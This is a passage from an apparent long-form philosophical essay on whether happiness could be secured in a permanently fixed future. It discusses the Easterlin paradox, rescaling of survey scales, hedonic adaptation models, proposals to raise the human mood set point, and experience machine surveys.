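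The pattern is common but not universal. Prati and Senik cite data from the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, in which the trend is flat in most of Western Europe and North America and in some fast-growing countries, such as India and Bangladesh, but not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe.

Easterlin's main explanation is that people's aspirations rise with their incomes. In his model, satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they aspire to have. Suppose a family earns $30,000 and thinks it needs $28,000 to live well. If its income later doubles to $60,000 but it now thinks it needs $58,000, the gap is still $2,000 and the family is no more satisfied. Some evidence supports this explanation. Researchers in Leiden found that people who earn more give a higher figure when asked for the minimum income they could live on. A Swiss study by Alois Stutzer found that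 people with higher income aspirations were less satisfied with their lives.

Like Brickman and Campbell, Easterlin thought that people compare themselves with others, so growth that makes everyone richer could leave average happiness unchanged. Prati and Senik note that these comparisons even reduce happiness overall if people compare themselves only with those above them.

These explanations have different implications for a fixed future. If inhabitants' aspirations adjusted to the conditions they were born into, good but unchanging conditions would leave them about as satisfied as people with much less, but their satisfaction would not decline over time. Social comparison would continue even if total wealth never changed, because people could still compete for rank.

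In 2008, the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed that the paradox existed. They found a positive relationship between economic growth and happiness over time, and argued that Easterlin had mistaken the lack of a statistically significant relationship for evidence that none existed. Japan had been one of his best examples, because its satisfaction scores had hardly moved during decades of rapid growth. Stevenson and Wolfers showed that the Japanese survey's questions had changed over the years, and that happiness tended to rise with income in each period when the questions stayed the same.

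Another objection is that much of the growth in the United States in recent decades went to the richest households. The typical American's income has grown much less than average income, so perhaps nobody should have expected a large increase in happiness.

Easterlin replied that his critics were measuring short-term changes in happiness rather than its long-term trend. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a short series of surveys will often show happiness and income moving together even if happiness does not rise over several decades. Some of his critics' series were short or had only two observations. His reply seems right about short series, but it does not solve the problem with the Japanese data, where a change in the survey questions could hide a real trend.

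The longest American series that Prati and Senik assembled gives Easterlin some support. It uses the Cantril ladder, which asks people to rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible for them) to 10 (the best possible). The average rose from 6.58 in 1959 to 7.28 in 2008, but nearly all of the increase came when the data switched from one survey programme to another, and there is no clear trend within any of the three programmes. Checking for changes in the survey therefore strengthens the case for a paradox in the United States, although it weakens the case in Japan.

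By 2010, the disagreement had narrowed. Clark and Senik (2010), in *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*, described the remaining question as whether the correlation between growth and happiness is "too small to matter". For founders, even a fairly small effect could matter if it lasted millions of years, but it would be a poor reason to delay everything else in pursuit of greater wealth.

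The average may also hide a change in how happiness is distributed. *The Great Happiness Moderation* (Clark, Flèche and Senik, 2012, preliminary draft) found that happiness had become more equal in most countries whose incomes had grown over the previous forty years. Fewer people reported either very low or very high happiness. If these reports reflect how people feel, a prosperous fixed future might be good at preventing misery but rather poor at producing joy.

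### Do people change how they use the scale?

All of these comparisons depend on a 7 meaning the same thing in every decade. But whole populations may come to judge their lives by a higher standard, as the families in the new Latin American houses may have done. An American in 1959 may have pictured the best possible life as a secure job and a house with a washing machine. By 2008, an American might have pictured foreign travel and good health at 85. Someone in 2008 could therefore feel better than their grandparents did and still choose the same number.

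This is rescaling. Rising aspirations lead people to grade their own lives more strictly without changing how satisfied they feel, whereas in Easterlin's account higher aspirations make people less satisfied than they would otherwise be with the same conditions. Prati and Senik emphasise that the two processes could produce exactly the same survey answers, that no study has definitively separated them, and that both may occur.

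They then work out how American life satisfaction would have changed if rescaling were the explanation, using a second question that asked people where they had stood on the ladder five years earlier. In 1964, Americans put themselves at 6.81 on average and said they had been at 5.92 in 1959. But Americans in 1959 had put themselves at 6.58. If people in 1964 remembered the past correctly, a life rated 6.58 on the old scale was rated only 5.92 on the new one.

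People may also misremember. To estimate by how much, Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall how they had stood at the first survey. The scale could hardly have changed in two weeks, but people's recollections were 0.12 points too low on average. Adding 0.12 to the 1964 recollection gives 6.04. Dividing 6.58 by 6.04 gives about 1.09, so if the bottom of the ladder stayed where it was, each step represented about 9 per cent more satisfaction than it had five years before.

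These small changes compound, so by 2008 each step would be worth about 2.4 times as much as in 1959, and the average American would be at 17.2 on the 1959 scale. If instead the whole scale moved up without stretching, satisfaction would have roughly doubled. Either way, satisfaction would have grown substantially alongside income, health and education, and there would be no paradox.

However, these figures are hard to believe. On either version, an American who chose 5 in 2008 was more satisfied than one who chose 10 in 1959. Prati and Senik show that their estimate keeps rising even if the memory error is five times as large as they found, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. But they have to assume that people misjudge their feelings of five years ago by the same amount as those of two weeks ago. They support this with a British survey in which people recalled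 their income equally well after one year and after two. People can look up or work out their past income, though, so the survey is weaker evidence about how well they remember feelings.

Easterlin had another explanation for the low recollections. When people are asked how satisfied they were five years ago, they may remember their smaller flat and old car and infer how satisfied they were from their current standards. They would then underestimate their past satisfaction and wrongly appear to have become happier.

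Several tests favour taking rescaling seriously, though none settles the matter:

- **Life events.** Among people in an online British panel, common events such as starting a job or paying off a debt accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in raw changes in satisfaction, and for 10 to 11 per cent after Prati and Senik corrected for rescaling.
- **Feeling better or worse.** In the same panel, the corrected changes also matched people's own statements about whether they were more satisfied than a year before. The correlation was 0.53 or 0.60, depending on the version, compared with 0.34 for the raw changes.
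- **Migration.** In a study of a lottery for migration to New Zealand, the winners earned much more and rated their position above the one they had held before they moved. They did not report higher well-being than unsuccessful applicants, and the researchers attributed the contradiction to rescaling.

The two results from the British panel are weaker than they look. The corrected change depends mainly on the difference between someone's current rating and their memory of last year, and they give both in the same interview. If people who have just found a job reason that last year must have been worse, their answers would produce both results even if they hadn't changed how they use the scale.

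Bad times make a better test because there is outside evidence that people were suffering. Ukrainians reported the same average life satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but after the correction the average fell by almost two points. In the first year of the Covid pandemic, reported satisfaction was at least as high as before in three quarters of the countries surveyed, although anxiety and depression disorders increased by about a quarter worldwide. In Germany and France, satisfaction rose in 2020 according to the raw figures but fell according to the corrected ones. Millions of people had left Ukraine by 2023, so the two Ukrainian samples represent somewhat different populations. Even so, it is more plausible that people in a war lower their idea of a good life than that the war did not affect how they felt.

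If people rescale this way, the flat trends in rich countries are weaker evidence that nobody there has become happier. Rescaling could also explain some of the narrowing in the spread of happiness, because the same differences in feeling take up fewer points on a stretched scale.

Rescaling would also make a fixed future difficult to monitor. Inhabitants' average reported satisfaction could stay at 7 for a thousand years while their actual feelings slowly improved or deteriorated. Asking them to compare their lives now with the past would help a little, but only as far back as they could remember.

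### What would keep people happy from birth

The evidence for lasting gains in happiness is strongest for lifting people out of poverty and insecurity. People in countries that are rich, stable and respectful of human rights have been happier for decades, including those who have never lived anywhere else. The income results suggest that most of the gain comes well before a country becomes as wealthy as today's richest economies. The Ukrainian figures suggest the same for security, if the correction for rescaling is roughly right.

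The evidence on health is more mixed. Life expectancy helps predict how happy a country is, and people who become disabled often stay less satisfied for years. But Diener and colleagues cite a study in which objective health had an average correlation of only 0.08 with happiness, and another in which blind people were as happy as people who could see. People who have always been healthy may take it for granted. They would still benefit from living longer, which surveys of average happiness don't measure, because 90 years at 7 out of 10 contain more happiness than 50 years at the same level.

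Good relationships probably help as well, though comparisons between nations offer little evidence for this beyond divorce rates. Unhappy countries might also have more divorces for other reasons. Lykken thought the most dependable source of well-being was doing something useful and doing it well. He offered this as a general observation about people, and the twin data do not test it.

Relative status is the least promising thing to fix permanently. Ranking some people above others might please those at the top, but it could not raise average happiness if each person's gain was someone else's loss. If people mostly compare themselves with those above them, smaller differences in status would make the population happier. Once people are comfortable, ever greater wealth also seems to add little to their happiness, unless rescaling has hidden most of its effect.

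All this evidence comes from a very short period. The American ladder series covers 49 years, less than two generations, while a million years would be about 40,000 generations. People in rich countries today also know that others are poor, and many have parents or grandparents who were. If part of their satisfaction comes from that contrast, it might fade in a world where people knew of poverty only from history. Over thousands of generations, the inhabitants' genes would also change, even if nobody altered them deliberately, so the temperaments that researchers measure today might no longer exist.

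## Why does adaptation happen, and could it be removed?

Adaptation limits how much lasting pleasure people get from good conditions, but it may also help them choose and learn. If it does, founders who designed inhabitants without it could leave them less able to look after themselves. However, the theories behind this worry apply best to a world that keeps changing. Some proposals would also keep adaptation but raise the level of happiness to which people return. The evidence is mainly mathematical models, computer simulations and one unusual medical case, so much of what follows is speculative.

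### Happiness as a measuring instrument

The economists Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for comparing options. They imagine a hunter-gatherer who looks for fruit wherever she expects the result to make her happiest. The amount she brings back depends partly on luck, and she feels more or less happy with it. Natural selection favours people whose feelings lead them to gather more, so Rayo and Becker ask which relationship between fruit and happiness would lead her to gather the most.

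If she could detect any difference in happiness, however small, happiness would only need to rise with the amount of fruit. Rayo and Becker add two limits. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum, because a brain can produce only so much reward. If two options differ too little in the happiness she expects from them, she can't tell which is better.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she can't notice a difference of less than 1. If the scale covers every harvest from 0 to 100 kilograms, harvests of 10 and 12 kilograms differ by only 0.2 points, so she has no reason to prefer the better hillside. If the scale covers only harvests between 5 and 15 kilograms, the same difference is worth 2 points. But if she then moves to a rich valley where every harvest is over 50 kilograms, they all score 10 and she can't choose between them. To remain useful, the scale has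 to move with the harvests available to her.

In the model, the best arrangement makes her as happy as possible if her harvest reaches a reference point and as unhappy as possible if it doesn't. The reference point is the harvest she could expect if she chose well. If strong feelings strain the body, the sudden jump between the two becomes a smooth S-shaped curve. Where good conditions tend to persist, her past harvests are evidence of what she should now expect. In the simplest case the best reference point is just her previous harvest, so a richer valley pleases her only once, and her average happiness is the same however rich she becomes.

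Other people's harvests matter for a similar reason. If everyone came home with little, the weather was probably bad, and her small harvest doesn't mean she chose badly. The model also implies that people get used to their neighbours' success. Someone whose neighbour has always been richer should mind less than someone whose neighbour has just overtaken them. A fixed future with permanent inequality might therefore cause less envy than a future in which people kept changing places.

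Rayo and Becker prove what would work best under their assumptions, but they don't show that human feelings evolved this way. Their model accounts for adaptation and social comparison with few assumptions, although they built it with both in mind. It also concerns the conditions our ancestors lived in, and they accept that it applies today only as far as people still have the traits that evolved then.

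Adaptation may have other functions and causes. Rayo and Becker note Frederick and Loewenstein's suggestion, in *Hedonic adaptation* (1999), that it protects people from extreme emotional states. Klausen and colleagues argue that it depends on judgement, ways of coping and people's physical and social surroundings, as well as on any automatic process like the eye's adjustment to light. A theory of the reward system alone would miss much of this. For example, a man who loses the use of his legs may adapt partly by taking up new interests and partly by moving to a flat without stairs.

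### Simulated agents that learn from disappointment

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for a different benefit. They used reinforcement learning, in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They judged each agent by the total reward it collected from its environment, but they let the agent learn from a different quantity, made up of three parts:

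- the reward itself
- the reward minus what the agent had learned to expect from that action
- the reward minus a fixed aspiration level

The second part corresponds to adaptation, because a reward the agent fully expects adds nothing. For each environment, the researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that produced the highest total reward, then compared the best agents of each type.

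Most of the environments were grids with walls, a few poisonous squares that subtracted a point, and traps that were hard to leave. One square contained food, which gave the agent a point for each step it spent there. In the easiest version, an agent that found the food could stay with it. In others, the program sent the agent to a random square after each visit, or moved the food every 1,250 steps. The average totals were as follows.

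| Environment | Reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent relocated after each visit | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent relocated after each visit | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

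Only the figures within a row are comparable, because the agents ran for different numbers of steps in different environments.

Aspirations helped because they encouraged exploration. An agent that learns only from food gives every empty square a value of zero, so it wanders more or less at random until it finds the food. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 receives a reward of −0.9 on an empty square, so it values that square below the ones it has not visited and moves on.

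Expectations helped most when the food moved. In a simplified version with four squares, the reward-only agent's estimate of the food square's value rose towards 100 and took a long time to fall after the food disappeared. For an agent with both expectations and aspirations, the estimate settled at about 1, so the agent soon looked elsewhere when the food was gone.

In the large grid, expectations corrected a problem that aspirations had caused. Agents with only an aspiration level sometimes began to avoid the food, because eating it led them back to squares that they had rated very negatively. Once an agent expected little of those squares, its value estimates stopped falling so far. This resembles a person getting used to bad conditions, and it was useful even though the environment did not change.

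Most of the improvement therefore came from the fixed aspiration level, which is not adaptation because a standard that never moves does not make a steady pleasure fade. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 that stays at the food keeps receiving 0.1 at every step. Learning from expectations alone made almost no difference in the small grid with fixed food and random relocation. If people resemble these agents, which is a large assumption, the inhabitants of a stable world might lose little by adapting less to good conditions.

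Dubey and colleagues also used the quantity an agent learned from as a crude measure of its momentary happiness. By this measure, the agents that performed best tended to be moderately unhappy. But when agents chose among ten options that all gave nearly the same reward, those with aspirations performed no better than those without and were less happy by the same measure. The same could happen to people in a world full of excellent options.

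Designers can also make an agent explore without dissatisfaction. In another task with ten options, one of which was usually much better than the rest, the researchers included a standard algorithm that favours options whose value is still uncertain. It had no aspiration level and collected 4,876 points on average, compared with 4,796 for the best agent with aspirations and 4,384 for the reward-only agent. It did worse than the agents with aspirations when the researchers shuffled the options halfway through, but it was not designed for changing conditions.

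None of these programs is known to feel anything, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure does not clearly separate liking something from wanting it. The results show that expectations and aspirations can help some simple learners, but it is much less certain that they explain human adaptation.

### A worked model

Some simple arithmetic brings out what adaptation would mean over a very long time. Let c stand for a person's circumstances and a for their reference level, meaning the circumstances they are used to. Their happiness is:

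happiness = b + k × (c − a)

Here b is their baseline, and k measures how strongly they react to a gap between what they have and what they are used to. In each period, the reference level closes a share r of that gap.

Suppose someone's circumstances improve permanently by 10 and r is 0.5. The gap is 10 in the first period, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. The gaps add up to 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. If k is 0.1, the improvement is worth one extra point of happiness in the first period and two points in total, even if the person lives for ever. Slower adaptation would make the total larger but still finite. With r at 0.1, the gaps would add up to 100.

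Constant improvement avoids this. If circumstances improve by g every period, the gap settles at g ÷ r, because the reference level then also rises by g each period. With g at 1 and r at 0.5, the gap settles at 2. Brickman and Campbell thought happiness would require this kind of endless stream of new good things, which a civilisation with finite resources could not provide for ever.

Founders also couldn't avoid the problem by spreading a limited improvement over a longer time. Each period, the reference level rises by r times the gap between it and actual circumstances, and it eventually rises by as much as the circumstances did. The gaps must therefore add up to the total improvement divided by r, however gradual the improvement is. If r is 0.5, an improvement of 10 produces gaps that add up to 20, whether it arrives all at once or over a million periods. Over a million periods, the average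 gap is 0.00002.

Someone born already used to good conditions is even worse off, because their reference level equals their circumstances, so their happiness stays at b throughout their life. They are as happy as someone born in a slum and already used to it. If children start with a low reference level and get used to their surroundings as they grow up, each generation has its own period of delight. The model does not determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

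All this assumes that people adapt completely. Suppose instead that only a share s of the reference level counts:

happiness = b + k × (c − s × a)

Suppose s is 0.6, and someone used to circumstances of 0 has them rise to 10. The term in brackets starts at 10, drops to 7, then to 5.5, and keeps falling toward 4 but never below it. A person born into circumstances of 10 and already used to them has a value of 4 from the start, while a person born into and used to circumstances of 0 has a value of 0. With s at 0.6, then, good conditions make people happier even if they have never known anything else.

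The lasting part soon matters more. In this example, the part that fades adds up to 12 over all time, while the part that lasts adds 4 every period and so reaches 12 by the end of the third. Over a million years, nearly all the extra happiness in a fixed future would come from whatever people don't get used to, even if that were only a small share of each improvement.

Rayo and Becker's theory allows for this kind of incomplete adaptation. In their general version, the reference point depends on a weighted sum of past results, and people adapt fully to a permanent change only if the weights add up to 1. The total of the weights plays the same role as s. The persistent differences in happiness between rich, secure countries and poor, insecure ones fit a total below 1 better than a total of 1, but these comparisons are too rough to estimate it.

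### Raising the baseline

Founders who could alter people's minds as well as their circumstances might also reduce r or s, so that people got used to good things more slowly or less completely. But if the reference level never moved, people would not get used to losses either, and a widow's grief might stay as strong as it was in the first week. The founders would presumably want people to keep adapting to bad events.

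Another option is to leave adaptation alone and raise b. The philosopher David Pearce has argued for this since the 1990s as part of a campaign to abolish suffering through biotechnology. HedWeb's *abolitionist project*, which states his case, claims that social reform and economic growth cannot lift people's happiness above a genetic ceiling. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* quotes him as saying that people with the present human genome would suffer even in a recreated Garden of Eden.

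Pearce's claim about Eden is plausible, since people there would presumably still quarrel and fall unhappily in love. His evidence for a ceiling is weaker because it comes from twin studies, which cannot show how far the average could rise, as the example of height illustrates.

Pearce's proposal does not depend on a ceiling. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetically engineering humans for enlightenment?* (2014), he wants to keep the hedonic treadmill but move the set point to "a vastly higher level". His model is the hyperthymic temperament, found in people who are unusually cheerful and energetic throughout their lives, and he suggests giving future people extra copies of the genes that promote it. HedWeb (2014) presents a thought experiment in which prospective parents choose their child's set point on a scale from −10 (a tendency to severe chronic depression) to +10 (a tendency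 to lifelong bliss).

Pearce wants people to keep feeling better when things go well and worse when they go badly, but feeling worse would mean a milder pleasure. HedWeb's *Can Science Abolish Suffering?* (2013) rejects constant euphoria as incompatible with critical insight, social responsibility and intellectual progress. In the model, Pearce's proposal raises b and leaves everything else unchanged. Someone born used to excellent conditions would still have no gap but would be very happy anyway, so adaptation would no longer be much of a threat to a fixed future.

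The psychologist Brock Bastian doubts that this could work. In a debate with Pearce about the proposal, he argued that people take good things for granted unless they can imagine life without them, and that a very high set point makes sense only in comparison with what is normal. If he is right, b cannot be raised for a whole population, because whatever level people share, even bliss, will come to feel neutral. But most people today report more pleasant than unpleasant emotion, which is hard to explain if whatever is normal feels neutral. The stable differences in happiness between people also suggest that a person's baseline depends on more than comparison with what is normal.

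Hyperthymic people are better evidence that someone can be both very happy and capable. HedWeb notes that some of them are high achievers. But this doesn't show that making an ordinary person equally cheerful would leave their abilities intact. Hyperthymic people today also live among others who worry more and may spot dangers for them. A population of only optimists would not have this help.

The genetics is also unproven. HedWeb names one gene, COMT, that influences the set point, but average mood probably depends on many genes, each contributing a little, and some of these may have other effects that people would want to keep.

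### Jo Cameron

The case of Jo Cameron, a woman in Scotland who feels hardly any pain or anxiety, is close to a natural experiment. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66, she had a thumb operation that is usually painful afterwards, and she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. She had earlier had a hip replaced because of severe arthritis, which she said had never hurt.

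Cameron has a rare deletion in a stretch of DNA near the gene FAAH, as well as a common variant of the gene itself. FAAH produces an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the blood of four people used for comparison. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the deletion was reproduced in cultured human cells, the activity of FAAH fell by about half. This makes it much more likely that the deletion is part of the cause.

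Habib and colleagues call her talkative, happy and optimistic, and she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. But her insensitivity also has drawbacks. She has cut and burned herself many times, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh. She says she never panics, even in danger, and has long had memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence.

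Cameron's life shows that a person can reach old age, raise children and stay active with very little pain or fear. It is much weaker evidence that biotechnology could raise everyone's mood. She is one patient, many people without the deletion are also cheerful, and a zero on an anxiety questionnaire indicates no distress rather than great joy. Nobody tested whether she gets used to good things more slowly than other people.

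Her case has not led to a treatment either. Mikaeili and colleagues report that over twenty years drug companies had developed many drugs to block the same enzyme, but none had reached the clinic. In one trial, such a drug caused a fatal brain reaction, which researchers later traced to its effects on other targets in the body.

### Minds built without adaptation

It might be easier to build a mind that does not adapt than to alter an existing one. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) assume that suitably designed minds running on computers could be conscious, which remains disputed. They observe that in humans, boredom and tolerance gradually reduce the enjoyment of repeated pleasures and of conditions that stay good. Designers could weaken both effects in a digital mind, so that intense pleasure continued indefinitely.

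Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that evolution may have given humans and other animals pains that are more intense than any of their pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating makes nearly as much difference per second. Designers not bound by this history could perhaps create pleasures as strong as the worst pains, or stronger. They describe this as more speculative than changing how much time a mind spends in the states that humans already know.

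They expect that advanced technology could also greatly improve the balance of pleasure and pain in humans, but this would be harder and riskier. It might require brain surgery or a long process of adjusting drugs, and a radical change could destroy a person's identity or other parts of human nature that people value. Designers of a new mind would have no existing person to harm. Founders might therefore be tempted to fill the future with new beings suited to its conditions, which would make the future good for its inhabitants without making it better for people like us.

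### Would anything still warn people of harm?

The main objection to all these proposals is that feelings are useful because they respond to what happens. If people felt wonderful whatever their circumstances, they would have no warning that something was wrong and little reason to fix it. Cameron's burns are a small example of this.

The objection is convincing against a mood that never varies, though whether constant bliss could still be a good life is a separate question that depends on the account of wellbeing. It is less convincing against removing adaptation, because adaptation can also hide harm. Suppose that circumstances worsen by 0.1 in every period and that people adapt completely, with r at 0.5. The gap settles at −0.2. After 1,000 periods, circumstances have fallen by 100, but people feel no worse than they did near the start. If each generation were born used to the conditions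 it found, it would notice even less. Someone whose reference level never moved would feel the whole fall. Adaptation may help people judge which option is better today while making it harder for them to notice a slow decline over centuries.

Pearce replies that differences in feeling can carry information wherever they occur on the scale. A mathematical point supports him. Shulman and Bostrom note that in standard decision theory, adding the same amount to the value of every outcome leaves an agent's choices unchanged. An agent that prefers an outcome worth 5 to one worth 2 will also prefer one worth 105 to one worth 102.

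But the range of feeling matters as well as its level. Suppose a person's feelings now run from −10 to +10 and they can only notice differences of at least 1, which gives them about 20 distinguishable steps. If their feelings ran from 0 to +20 instead, they would still have about 20 steps, and Rayo and Becker's argument would still apply. But if engineers could not extend the top of the range, feelings would have to fit between 0 and +10. That would leave about 10 steps, and people would miss some differences they can now detect. Raising mood without losing information therefore requires either pleasures beyond the present human maximum or a finer sensitivity to small changes, and nobody has demonstrated either.

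The simulations reveal a further difficulty. Dubey and colleagues describe an agent with an aspiration level of −0.1, which receives +0.1 on every empty square. Because it still values unexplored squares at zero, it keeps returning to empty squares it already knows and will probably never find the food. Every experience has gone up by the same amount, and the differences between them are intact, but the agent's estimates of places it has never visited have not gone up to match. A designer could try to raise these too. In human terms, people whose lives felt delightful would also have to expect something even better from the unknown, or they might never look for it. (Losing interest in the world is a different problem from losing pleasure in it, and could arise even in someone who felt no worse.)

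It is also unclear whether a smaller pleasure would make people act quickly enough in an emergency. Pain is useful to someone with a hand on a hot stove largely because it is hard to ignore. A sudden drop from intense to mild pleasure might work as well, but there is no human evidence on this. Cameron's case does not provide any, since Habib and colleagues do not report that milder pleasures warned her of injury in place of pain.

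A warning does not have to be a feeling. A smoke alarm gives useful information without suffering, and a digital mind might have a separate process that detected damage and made it act. For people, an institution could monitor air, food supplies and disease, and fix problems before anyone felt worse. That would guard against dangers the founders had thought to list. But if something else was missing from the inhabitants' lives, their own unhappiness might have been the only sign of it.

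## What must a fixed future secure if only happiness counts?

If hedonism is true, a fixed future is good for its inhabitants to the extent that it feels good to live in. They need not understand their world or have any opinion of it. Conditions matter only through the feelings they produce, so adaptation threatens this account more directly than the others, and a hedonist founder would have to fix the feelings themselves. The most efficient way to do this might be to make every mind feel the same intense pleasure for ever, a future that many people find appalling. Many philosophers have thought that Nozick's experience machine refutes hedonism. Surveys suggest that it proves less than that, though most people do seem to care about more than how their lives feel. Some accounts of happiness also require the inhabitants to have a certain attitude, but designers could usually supply that too.

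### Adding up experience

Hedonists can express wellbeing as a sum. Let h(t) stand for how pleasant a person's experience is at time t, with negative values for unpleasant experience and zero for neutral. If her life lasts from time 0 to time T, then:

wellbeing = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

To calculate the total happiness in a life, we multiply the intensity of each experience by how long it lasts and add up the results. Someone who lives for 80 years at an average of 3 has a total of 240, while someone who lives for 60 years at an average of 5 has 300. Pleasure here includes any experience that feels good, such as being absorbed in a novel. Jeremy Bentham held roughly this view. John Stuart Mill thought the pleasures of the intellect were also better in quality than bodily ones, so his version would need an extra weight for each kind of pleasure.

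If only happiness counts, a marriage in which the husband secretly despises his wife is as good for her as a loving one, provided she never suspects it and it feels the same to her. The order of experiences makes no difference either, so a life that gets steadily worse can be as good as one that gets steadily better. Repetition does no harm in itself, and the thousandth identical evening adds as much as the first if it is just as pleasant.

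If only happiness counts, an inhabitant who enjoys her days is doing well even if she thinks the founders were tyrants, and a neighbour who admires the founders but is always anxious is doing badly. A baby with no opinion of the founders can do better than either.

The formula covers one person's life. Judging a whole future by adding up many people's totals is a further step, which a hedonist about wellbeing can reject.

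### Why adaptation matters most to a hedonist

Suppose that founders guarantee everyone a warm house, good medical care and plenty of free time for a million years. If health is on the objective list, the guarantee benefits people even when they never think about it. On the preference satisfaction view, it also benefits them if they want to be healthy. For a hedonist, it matters only if it affects happiness, and it doesn't if people adapt completely and are born used to these conditions. Adaptation is usually incomplete, but this is less reassuring for hedonists than for others, because the Swedish lottery winners showed a clear lasting gain only in satisfaction, not in happiness or mental health.

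A hedonist founder would therefore do better to specify the feeling and leave the conditions open. But an institution with this goal would need to know how people felt, and rescaling makes their ratings an unreliable guide. If required to keep ratings high, it might also find it easier to teach people to give high ratings than to make them happy. It might not even know whether digital minds had any experience to measure.

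### A future of uniform bliss

If only happiness matters, founders have no reason to preserve anything that doesn't contribute to it. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a future filled with "happiness machines", blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. In the most extreme version, each mind would have a single, unchanging experience of the greatest possible pleasure. It would know nothing, remember nothing and have no relationships. Its h would be constant, so its wellbeing would accumulate at the same rate for ever.

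Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if only conscious experience matters, a future of people with rich and varied lives might waste enormous resources. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rich life uses 100 units of energy and has an average h of 6, while a blissful mind uses 1 unit and has an h of 10. The energy for one rich life could support 100 blissful minds, with a combined h of 1,000. But most of the difference between 6 and 1,000 comes from the number of minds, and that part matters only to someone who thinks that creating more happy beings makes the future better. A founder who cared only about how well each inhabitant fared would compare 10 with 6.

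Hedonists can defend this future against the complaint that it would be tedious and lonely. Boredom and loneliness are unpleasant, and these minds would feel neither. People who recoil from it may be imagining their own present minds trapped in an empty room. Hedonists can also explain why we care so much about knowledge and friendship. Both have been dependable sources of pleasure, and losing a friend hurts, so we could easily come to value friendship for its own sake even if only the pleasure did us any good. The rich lives would also contain grief and disappointment, which the blissful minds would not feel.

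These replies weaken the objection but don't show that pleasure is enough. We would have the same reasons to become attached to our friends if friendship were also good in itself. Hedonists and their opponents disagree about whether a life can lack something without the person noticing, so the fact that a blissful mind would not miss anything doesn't settle the dispute.

Few people seem to find the hedonist's case persuasive. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, asked people about a machine that would give everyone pure pleasure without a simulated world, and only 5.3 per cent thought this would be a good future to achieve. But those who rejected it may have had reasons other than concern for the people inside. Someone could think that everyone in the machine would be very well off and still regret the end of music and science.

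### The experience machine argument

Uniform bliss lacks so many things that it is hard to tell which absence bothers people. The experience machine in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) isolates one of them. Its users believe they have friends, face difficulties and achieve things, but none of it is real. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life, and expected most readers to think not. He suggested three reasons. We want to do things, not merely have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And the machine would confine us to a reality made by humans.

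Hedonism may be true even if most people would refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, a very pleasant life in the machine is better for a person than a less pleasant real life.
2. Most people would nevertheless choose the real life.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.

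The argument applies to any theory on which wellbeing depends only on how life feels from the inside. Its weak point is the third step, because people could refuse for many other reasons, such as expecting the machine to break down or feeling that they must look after their children. Nozick told readers to ignore such concerns, but they may not be able to.

Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 66 of them preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine had rejected some stipulation of the case, such as that the machine works perfectly. Philosophers may not be much better at accepting the stipulations. Löhr (2018) found that failures of imagination affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39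 per cent of other people. This makes it harder to rely on expert opinion, which is strongly against the machine. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter it or leaned that way, while 13 per cent said they would or leaned towards entering.

### Leaving the machine

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave it when they learn they are already inside. Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this with students who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had never studied philosophy. He asked them to imagine learning that their whole lives had been a simulation. One version of the scenario gave no details of their real lives, another said they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third said they were multimillionaire artists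 in Monaco.

Weijers designed a case meant to favour neither side. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences. He must now choose reality or the machine for the rest of his life, and will forget having chosen. Weijers asked the students what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else. Rowland (2017) changed the case in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

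In the conference presentation *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) again examined what people would choose for themselves. One group considered an offer to live permanently in a very enjoyable machine. Another considered the same offer while imagining that all their family and friends had already moved into separate machines.

| Case | Survey | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
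| Nozick's original case | Weijers | 79 | 16% |
| Already inside, real life not described | De Brigard | 24 | 46% |
| Already inside, really a prisoner | De Brigard | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside, really rich in Monaco | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | Weijers | 77 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | Rowland | 81 | 10% |
| Offered a place in a machine | Weijers | 140 | 42% |
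| Same offer, family and friends in their own machines | Weijers | 101 | 68% |

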